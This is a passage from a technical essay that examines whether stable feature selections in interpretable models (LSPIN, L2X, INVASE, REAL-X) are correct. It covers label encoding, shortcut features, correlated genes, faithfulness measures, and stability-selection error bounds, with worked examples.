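The same rise would appear if the masks revealed the digit. LSPIN's selector was trained with the labels, so its masks can pass label information to k-means. If the selector keeps one set of bright pixels for every 3 and another for every 8, masked 3s lie close together and far from masked 8s, even if those pixels have nothing to do with the digits' shapes. LSPIN's diversity of more than 99 means that the typical masks of different digits have almost no pixels in common, as this explanation requires.

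This is an inference, not a finding that LSPIN encodes labels, and the evidence from the other methods is mixed. L2X, which can encode labels, had a k-means accuracy of 89.56%, but REAL-X, which is designed to discourage encoding, had nearly the same accuracy. INVASE, whose masks barely differ between digits, scored 43.02%, lower than the accuracy on unmasked images.

TabNet seems to count against the inference. Yang and colleagues suspect it of encoding because it is accurate even though it selects black pixels, yet its k-means accuracy was only 43.22%. However, if the data store black as 0, a selected black pixel looks the same as an unselected pixel in the masked image, so k-means could not detect a code made of such pixels. LSPIN multiplies pixels by gates, which leaves zeros unchanged, so a code would have to use nonzero pixels. Its preference for bright pixels therefore does not rule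 out encoding.

A classifier trained on LSPIN's masks alone would help show whether the clustering result depends on the pixel values. If the classifier scored close to 11%, the clustering result would have to come from the values. If it scored above 90%, the clustering result would not be evidence that the values matter, and the next step would be to swap the values or apply STRIPE-X.

### A mark that the whole class shares

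A feature can predict the label in one dataset and still have nothing to do with the class. Puli and colleagues cite DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), who used explanations of this kind on models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and found that the models can rely on signals unrelated to the body.

Such a shortcut typically arises because the examples of different classes come from different places. If one hospital supplied most of the COVID-19 images and printed a letter in the corner of each, the letter predicts the disease. A selector that picks the corner has high same-class, neighbour and retraining stability. It is also faithful, since the prediction depends on the corner. It passes the tests for encoding because the letter's presence is informative whether or not the model selected it. Accuracy is also high, as long as the test images come from the same hospitals.

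A stability penalty makes this worse, because printed marks stay in one place while the location of disease often varies between patients. Suppose a model may select one region per image. It makes 10% errors if it selects the corner and 8% if it selects the diseased part of the lung, which is in a different region for almost every patient. With the same loss as in the two-subtype example, selecting the diseased part gives a loss of 0.08 + 2λ₂, and selecting the corner gives 0.10. The corner therefore has the lower loss whenever the stability weight λ₂ is above 0.01. At a hospital that prints no letter, the resulting model would miss every case.

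The quickest test for a shortcut is to average the masks of each class and look at where the selections fall. Selections that cluster on a mark in the corner of an X-ray are easy to notice. Covering the mark in some images and pasting it into others then shows whether the predictions depend on it. Gene data can't be inspected this way, but one can check whether the selected genes also predict which laboratory processed the cells, or on which day. If they do so within a single cell type, the selection may reflect the processing rather than the biology. Some shortcuts, such as a slight difference in contrast between two scanners, are harder to spot, and only data from a new source will reveal them.

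### One gene that stands for several

If several genes carry the same information, the sparsity penalty makes the selector keep only one of them, and a stability penalty makes it keep the same one for the whole class. The resulting list is short and stable, but it wrongly suggests that the missing genes are irrelevant. This may not matter for a diagnostic kit, which needs only one gene from the group, but it matters a great deal to someone looking for the cause of a disease, because the cause may be a gene the model never selected.

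Ellinson and colleagues show how much harder selection becomes with correlated features. On their three tasks with a switch, about 4% of the features *Hide&Seek* selected were wrong when the data were artificial and the features independent. They then repeated the tasks with the records of credit card customers, whose bills and payments are similar from month to month. The share of wrong selections rose to between 28% and 39%, and INVASE and REAL-X did about as badly. Real records differ from artificial data in other ways too, so correlation may not explain the whole increase.

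The top-ten lists from all six methods compared on the breast-cancer data differed, and only ESR1, CCNB2 and C6orf26 appeared in at least five of them. The paper doesn't establish how much of the disagreement comes from correlated genes and how much from noise, but a laboratory with only one of these lists couldn't tell that the methods disagreed.

The quickest test, which needs no training, is to compute the correlation between each selected gene and all the others and list its closely correlated partners next to it. A stronger test is to remove the selected gene from the data and retrain the model. If accuracy holds and the model selects a partner instead, the two genes are interchangeable for prediction. Retraining also detects cases where two or three genes together replace the selected one, which pairwise correlations can miss.

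### Consistency, honesty and trust

Inconsistent selections are still undesirable. If two nearly identical tumours get unrelated sets of genes, a doctor can do little with either. Unexplained variation can also be a sign that the inputs driving the selection are hidden from the reader. Puli and colleagues note that when a selection encodes the label, inputs outside the mask control which features appear in it, so the reader sees the features change but cannot find out why.

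An explanation should be only as steady as the model it describes. Suppose a model has overfitted and relies on gene 1 for some patients and gene 2 for others, with no pattern that a biologist could recognise. A faithful explanation must switch between the two genes. One that named gene 1 for everybody would be easier to read but wrong for many of the patients. A stability penalty on a built-in selector can remove the switching from the model itself, whereas smoothing the output of a separate explainer only hides it. When an explanation is erratic, the first step is therefore to find out whether the model or the explainer is the source.

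None of the three studies below shows that consistent explanations earn more trust, though people often assume they do. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* found that the explanations of some graph networks change from one training run to the next, and says this can confuse users and reduce their trust. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. The radiologists in the study by Jethani and colleagues judged whether each selection was sufficient for a diagnosis, not whether selections were consistent between patients. The comparison by ElShawi and colleagues comes closer, but it doesn't support the assumption, because MAPLE did best on identity while Anchors did best on trust.

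More trust would not always be good either. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that an unfaithful explanation could lead a clinician to rely on a diagnosis for the wrong reasons. Such an explanation might be more persuasive if it were stable. It would be useful to show clinicians equally stable explanations from a sound model and from one with a planted shortcut, then measure whether they trust the sound model more.

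## Testing whether the stable features are correct

A selected feature can be wrong in two ways. The model's prediction may not depend on it, or the prediction may depend on it although the feature has nothing to do with the class. Covering a letter printed on a chest X-ray can show that a model relies on it, but showing that the letter is irrelevant to the disease requires information that no experiment on the model alone can provide. This information can come from features that the experimenter planted, genes that biologists already understand, or data from another hospital.

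### Removing features and watching the prediction

One can test whether a prediction depends on a feature by replacing the feature with a neutral value and measuring how far the score of the predicted class falls. The faithfulness score that Yang and colleagues report is the correlation between these drops and the features' importances. Suppose four pixels have importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and replacing them lowers the class score by 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The correlation is 1, and it would still be 1 if the drops were a hundred times smaller. A high correlation therefore shows that the importances are in the right proportion, but not that the prediction depends much on any pixel.

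On the digits, nonlinear LSPIN with the stability penalty scored 0.917, REAL-X 0.885, INVASE 0.864, L2X 0.791, TabNet 0.759 and the random forest with SHAP 0.531. INVASE scored higher than L2X even though it was less accurate and picked nearly the same pixels for every digit. It is also unclear what the test correlates for LSPIN, because fully open gates cannot rank the pixels in a mask and Yang and colleagues do not say what they used instead.

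*How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) describes two general problems with removal tests. First, the result depends on the neutral value, and the test may favour explainers that use the same value internally. On MNIST, for example, replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so the test cannot detect a model's reliance on that pixel. Second, as Jiang and colleagues also noted, the altered input may be unlike the training data. ROAR avoids this second problem by training a new classifier after each removal, but it then no longer tests what the original model relied on. If genes 1 and 2 carry the same information and gene 1 is removed, the new classifier can use gene 2 and stay accurate, even if the original model depended entirely on gene 1.

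#### Measures that rank explanations in opposite orders

Two common measures remove whole groups of features. Write f(x) for the score of the predicted class, x_S for the input with only the selected features, and x_−S for the input without them. Then

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x_S),
comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x_−S).

A low sufficiency value is better because the selected features then nearly reproduce the original score. Comprehensiveness should be high, which means the model does badly without those features.

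Suppose a model uses three genes and gives a cell's type a score of 0.95. Genes 1 and 2 are near-duplicates, and gene 3 carries separate information:

| Selected gene | Score with only this gene | Sufficiency | Score without this gene | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Gene 3 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.09 |

Gene 1 is the better explanation by sufficiency, and gene 3 is better by comprehensiveness. Neither measure is wrong. With gene 1 alone, the model makes nearly the same prediction as with all the genes, but removing gene 1 barely changes the prediction because gene 2 can take its place.

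A third measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each feature a number. It is the average squared difference between the change in score predicted from those numbers and the actual change. Removing genes 1, 2 and 3 one at a time lowers the score by 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09. An explanation with the values (0.01, 0.01, 0.90) has an infidelity of 0.22, because it exaggerates the effect of gene 3. The values (0.02, 0.01, 0.01) have an infidelity of only 0.002, although they rank gene 1 first. The first explanation has the better comprehensiveness for the top gene, because removing gene 3 lowers the score more than removing gene 1.

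*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. It argues that the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model, and that the intended use has to determine this. For example, a diagnostic kit that will measure only the selected genes needs sufficiency, while finding out which gene the model cannot predict well without needs comprehensiveness. The paper's own example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Even there, the setting justifies only some of the choices in a bank's proposed procedure. It therefore seems best to choose the measure before seeing any scores, since otherwise one can usually find a measure that favours the preferred model.

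With built-in selection, the result also depends on whether pixels are removed before or after selection. If LSPIN's mask stays fixed, sufficiency is zero by construction because the predictor receives only the selected pixels, and comprehensiveness measures how the predictor responds to an empty image. Removing pixels before selection is more informative. The selector may then produce a different mask, so removing an unselected pixel can change the prediction. This can reveal switches that are missing from the mask, such as the troponin level in the earlier example.

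### Adding features instead

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tests an explanation by adding features to it. In one example, LIME selects parts of a photograph that are enough for an image classifier to still label it a loggerhead turtle. Adding three more parts changes the label to "coral reef". The selected parts therefore don't guarantee the prediction when more of the photograph is included.

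They define the stability rate of a selection S as

τ_r = the probability that the prediction stays the same when up to r features are added to S,

where every possible enlarged selection is equally likely. "Hard stability" requires that none of them change the prediction. "Soft stability" is the rate itself. Both concern the prediction when the mask changes, whereas neighbour stability concerns the mask when the input changes.

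Checking every enlarged selection is usually impossible, but random ones give a reliable estimate. To get within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, one needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random selections. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, that is 738, however many features the data have. If the prediction survives every time, fewer are enough. After 59 successes in a row, one can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the enlarged selections would change the prediction.

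This guarantee covers typical additions and can miss rare harmful ones. An MNIST mask with 8 pixels has 301,477 enlarged versions with up to two extra pixels. Suppose one pixel always flips the prediction when it is added. Only 0.26% of the enlarged masks contain that pixel, so the stability rate is 99.7%, and a sample of 59 random masks would miss it about six times out of seven. Also, most pixels in a digit image are black, and adding a black pixel to a masked image changes nothing. Drawing the extra pixels only from the bright ones would make the test more demanding for digits.

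Jin and colleagues also find that mild smoothing can raise the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. The smoothed model averages predictions over copies of the input in which each feature is kept with probability λ. In theory, this multiplies the gap between 1 and a lower bound on the rate by λ, so with λ = 0.75 a bound of 0.80 would rise to 0.85. The result applies to the smoothed model, not the original one.

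A high stability rate is not evidence that the selected features matter outside the model. If a letter printed on a lung scan dominates a model's prediction, adding parts of the lung to the selected features will rarely change that prediction.

### Planted features, known markers and new patients

The most direct way to test correctness is to create data in which the experimenter knows the relevant features. Yang and colleagues did this with five artificial tasks, E1 to E5. In E1, E2 and E3, the sign of feature 11 determines which other features matter. E4 has two groups that depend on different pairs of features, plus 46 columns of noise. In E5, a regression task, the outcome depends on the product of two features, and a third feature determines which two.

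| Task | Features | LSPIN, F1 score | LSPIN, accuracy | Best rival, F1 score | That rival's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 11 | 0.976 | 94.0% | REAL-X, 0.831 | 85.0% |
| E2 | 11 | 0.860 | 95.0% | REAL-X, 0.709 | 88.5% |
| E3 | 11 | 0.930 | 89.0% | REAL-X, 0.782 | 86.0% |
| E4 | 50 | 0.962 | 98.0% | REAL-X, 0.851 | 90.0% |
| E5 | 21 | 1.000 | error 0.002 | L2X, 0.608 | error 0.513 |

These figures are for the nonlinear version of LSPIN, and the methods compared with it do not include the linear version. A model would get LSPIN's F1 score of 0.86 on E2 if it found every relevant feature and added one irrelevant feature for every three relevant ones. L2X was almost as accurate as LSPIN on E2, at 94.5%, but its F1 score was only 0.605, so comparing accuracy alone would not have shown how much worse its selections were.

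This is good evidence that LSPIN's gates can find the right features, at least when the features are independent or nearly so. It is not evidence about the stability penalty, which was off in all five tasks. Turning the penalty on would be a hard test because it would also pull together masks that should differ. In E1, two examples are typically about 4.6 apart if feature 11 has the same sign in both, and 4.8 apart if it does not. A Gaussian kernel with a width of 5 gives such pairs weights of 0.66 and 0.63, so the penalty would pull their masks together almost equally strongly, although the correct masks for opposite signs differ in six features. If the F1 score did not fall as the penalty's weight increased, that would be the first direct evidence that LSPIN can have more stable masks without choosing worse features.

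Real data can also contain features that are known to be irrelevant. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, used 115 samples of a bacterium with 4,088 genes, where the outcome was how fast the bacterium produces vitamin B2. They kept six genes associated with the outcome and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across samples, which broke any link with vitamin production. A lasso, a linear model with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, included 14 of the shuffled genes when cross-validation chose its penalty.

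Meinshausen and Bühlmann used the same shuffle for all 4,082 genes, which preserved the correlations among these genes but removed their correlations with the six unshuffled ones. An irrelevant gene is easiest to select by mistake when it is correlated with a relevant one, and this design excludes such genes. The six unshuffled genes may not all be relevant either, since they were drawn from the 200 with the strongest association with the response in the same data.

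Testing against known marker genes avoids some of this artificiality. LSPIN, for example, recovered ITGAM and PDGFRA almost perfectly. Such a test can count the known genes a model finds, but it can't show that an unfamiliar gene was wrongly selected, because that gene may be a marker that hasn't been identified yet.

The natural check for new genes is an independent cohort of patients whom other researchers recruited and measured elsewhere. Researchers can fix the list of genes in advance and test whether they predict the outcome in the new patients, or repeat the whole selection and compare the lists. Two random lists of ten genes out of 2,000 share 0.05 genes on average and have about a 1 in 95,000 chance of sharing three or more, so three shared genes would be strong evidence against pure chance. They could still reflect a shortcut present in both hospitals' data, and a second list with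 no genes in common could consist of near-duplicates of genes in the first.

### Training again, and with another architecture

Retraining a model is easier than finding new patients. Fel and colleagues propose two measures for image models. The measures compare explanations of the same image, rather than of different images in one class, because objects appear in different places in different images.

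They split the data into five parts and train five models, each without one of the parts. For every image, they then compare the explanation from the model that did not train on it with the explanations from the other four. The distance between two explanations is 1 minus the absolute rank correlation of their pixel importances. The distances go into one set if both models classify the image correctly, and into another if only one does. The first measure, MeGe, is

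MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance when both models are correct).

The second, ReCo, measures how well a single threshold separates the two sets. A threshold's score is the share of distances below it that come from the "both correct" set, plus the share of distances above it that come from the other set, minus 1. ReCo is the highest score across all thresholds.

For example, suppose the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 when both models are correct, and 0.3 and 0.6 when only one is. MeGe is 1/1.233 = 0.81. With a threshold of 0.4, four distances are at or below the threshold, and three of them are from cases where both models are correct. The only distance above it is from a case where one model is correct. The value is therefore 0.75 + 1 − 1 = 0.75, which is the highest for any threshold.

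On 50 classes of ImageNet, the explainer RISE scored 0.66 on MeGe and 0.59 on ReCo, while SmoothGrad scored 0.36 and 0.02. (The MeGe formula cannot give less than 0.5 with the stated distance, so the calculation must have used some other scaling.) The scores also depend on the network. On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad's ReCo rose from 0.15 for an ordinary network to 0.90 for a similarly accurate one whose output can change no faster than its input.

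Fel and colleagues also deliberately damaged their models by adding noise to up to 30% of the layers or training with up to 30% wrong labels. Both measures fell as the damage increased. A removal-based faithfulness score barely changed, because an explanation of a bad model can still be accurate. This is a strong reason not to rely on faithfulness alone.

However, they go too far in suggesting that stability across retraining ensures similar evidence across a class, such as the black fur around every panda's eyes. The explanation for each panda image could stay the same through every retraining but differ from those for other pandas. For LSPIN, one would therefore compute both the agreement between runs for each image and the agreement between same-class images within each run.

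Agreement between runs has limits of its own. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained six image networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. They trained each network ten times, with different random seeds and splits of the data, and compared heatmaps of the regions that influenced its predictions. The agreement in this table is for heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM:

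| Network | Correlation between heatmaps from different runs | Overlap of the top 5% of pixels | Correlation with human ratings | The same, after accounting for image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
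| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.01 |

Heatmaps from different networks agreed much less. With a method that masks patches of pixels, their average correlation was close to zero for every pair of networks except the two VGG networks, at 0.35. LIME's heatmaps also agreed weakly, and Grad-CAM's agreed moderately at best. Barlow Twins and DenseNet161 predicted the ratings about equally well, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either network's heatmaps.

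VGG16 had the most repeatable explanations, as measured by overlap, but it had learned to predict image quality, which people's authenticity ratings follow closely. Once the analysis accounts for quality, its predictions carry almost no information about authenticity. The two VGG networks also agreed more than any other pair under pixel masking, so even agreement between architectures can come from a shared mistake, particularly if the architectures are closely related.

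Some of the agreement within each network arose because Re Depaolini and Hasson retrained only the last few layers and kept the rest fixed. An average over all 60 trained models had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, higher than that of any single network. This suggests that different networks use different useful cues, so their heatmaps can disagree without all being wrong.

### When stability does support correctness

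Under certain assumptions, repeated selection puts a limit on the number of wrong features. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's method, stability selection, runs a selection procedure on many random halves of the data and keeps the features that it selects in at least a share π of them. If the procedure selects q features per half on average, from p in total, the expected number V of irrelevant features on the final list satisfies

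E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p).

With q = 10, p = 2,000 and π = 0.9, the bound is 100/(0.8 × 2,000) = 0.0625. On average, at most one such list in 16 would contain a wrong feature. Selecting 50 features per half instead of 10 raises the bound to 1.56, because the bound grows with the square of q.

The square comes from comparing two halves that have no examples in common. If the procedure treats all irrelevant features alike and does no worse than guessing, it selects a given irrelevant feature in one half with probability at most q/p, here 0.005. The halves are independent, so it selects that feature in both with probability at most 0.005² = 0.000025. A feature that appears in 90% of all halves must appear in both halves of at least 80% of the pairs. The probability of that is at most 0.000025/0.8, and summing over 2,000 features gives 0.0625.

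In the vitamin data, stability selection clearly separated at least four of the six real genes from the shuffled ones, compared with three for the ordinary lasso. When the penalty was also randomly reweighted, all six ranked above every shuffled gene.

#### What the bound assumes

The examples must be independent and come from the same source. The irrelevant features must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change how likely the procedure is to select them. The procedure must also be no worse than random guessing at picking relevant features over irrelevant ones. Finally, one needs to know q. Slides from ETH Zürich suggest keeping only the ten features with the largest lasso coefficients in each run, so that q cannot exceed 10. They also show how to solve the formula for the threshold, given a chosen error. To allow one wrong feature out of 2,000 on average, π = 0.525 would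 be enough. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) reports that Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 and about 100 subsamples.

The exchangeability assumption is doubtful for gene data, where some irrelevant genes are correlated with relevant ones and others are not. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) drops this assumption by always using both halves of each split and changing what the bound counts. The new bound limits the number of selected features that the procedure would rarely select from a random half of the data. It applies more widely, but it no longer limits the number of irrelevant features selected, because it leaves out irrelevant genes that the procedure selects often.

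Such genes are a real possibility. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026), in *2D Stability Selection*, simulated 100 examples with 1,000 features. Five features were relevant, and ten others were irrelevant but correlated with those five. On average, the lasso selected the ten correlated irrelevant features in 47% of the random halves and the four weaker relevant features in 56%. A threshold of 0.9 would have excluded both groups. In this simulation, the lasso can keep selecting an irrelevant feature however large the sample if that feature has the same correlation, as little as 0.23, with each of the five relevant features.

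Resampling examples doesn't help here because it leaves the correlations between features intact, so Nouraie and colleagues add random noise to the features themselves. At a noise standard deviation of 0.4, the impostors were already selected less often, while the weak relevant features still had selection rates of at least 54%. At 0.5, the impostors' selection rate fell to 9%, but with much stronger noise the weak relevant features were no longer selected either. In their simulations, an elastic net, which adds a second penalty on large coefficients, excluded the impostors without this added noise. They also show that either remedy can make the selection worse in other data.

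#### Why agreement between examples earns no such bound

Same-class stability does not fit this formula, because the masks for different cells are not independent tests of a gene. They all come from one selector, with one set of weights learned from one training set. If an irrelevant gene happened to differ between the cell types in that training set, the selector may repeat the same error by opening that gene's gate for every cell. LSPIN could therefore select a gene for 95% of the cells of one type even if the gene is irrelevant.

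In the worst case, none of the 2,000 genes is relevant and the model selects the same ten for all 1,000 cells. All ten genes are wrong, yet each has a selection frequency of 100%. The formula would have given 0.0625 as the number of wrong genes. A stability penalty makes this problem worse because it raises the selection frequency directly. Repeating the runs with new random seeds helps only partly, because all the runs still share the same chance patterns in the training data.

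To get an error bound for LSPIN, one would retrain it on many random halves of the data. After each run, one would reduce the masks for a cell type to a list of at most ten genes, for example those that the model selects for the most cells in that half. The final selection would be the genes on at least 90% of these lists, with at most 0.0625 wrong genes per type on average if the assumptions hold. Each list should be computed only on the cells in its own half, because using one common set of cells would make the two lists from a split dependent. *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (Sankaran, 2021) adds that when a network learns the features itself, for instance from tissue images, the samples used to learn them must not be reused to test them, or the features will look more important than they are.

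### What to report

The following checklist covers the main points that a reader needs in order to judge a claim of stable selection. The right-hand column applies it to LSPIN's experiment with the digits:

| What to report | LSPIN on the digits |
|---|---|
| Which examples the score compares | Nearby images, but no radius |
| Settings of the penalty | Weights of 0 and 0.1, batches of 100 images, but no kernel |
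| Agreement within each class, next to agreement between classes | Pictures of selected pixels within each digit, and a diversity score between digits |
| Accuracy and mask size, with and without the penalty | 98.29% with 6 pixels, 98.45% with 7 |
| Faithfulness, and how the test removes features | Correlation of 0.917 with the penalty and 0.987 without; no retraining after removals |
| A classifier trained on the masks alone | Missing |
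| Recovery of planted features with the penalty on | Missing; the penalty was off in E1 to E5 |
| Spread over several training runs | Missing |
| Agreement between runs on the same image | Missing |
| Agreement between architectures on the same image | Scores for a linear and a nonlinear predictor, but no comparison of their masks |
| Data from a new source | Accuracy on rotated digits, but not how the masks change |

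Ten training runs, five at each of the two penalty weights, would be enough to compute the within-class scores, evaluate the mask-only classifier, and measure the spread and the agreement between runs. They would not show whether the more stable pixels are the correct ones, because nobody knows which pixels are correct for the digit 3. Testing that requires applying the penalty in tasks like E1 to E5, where the correct features are known.
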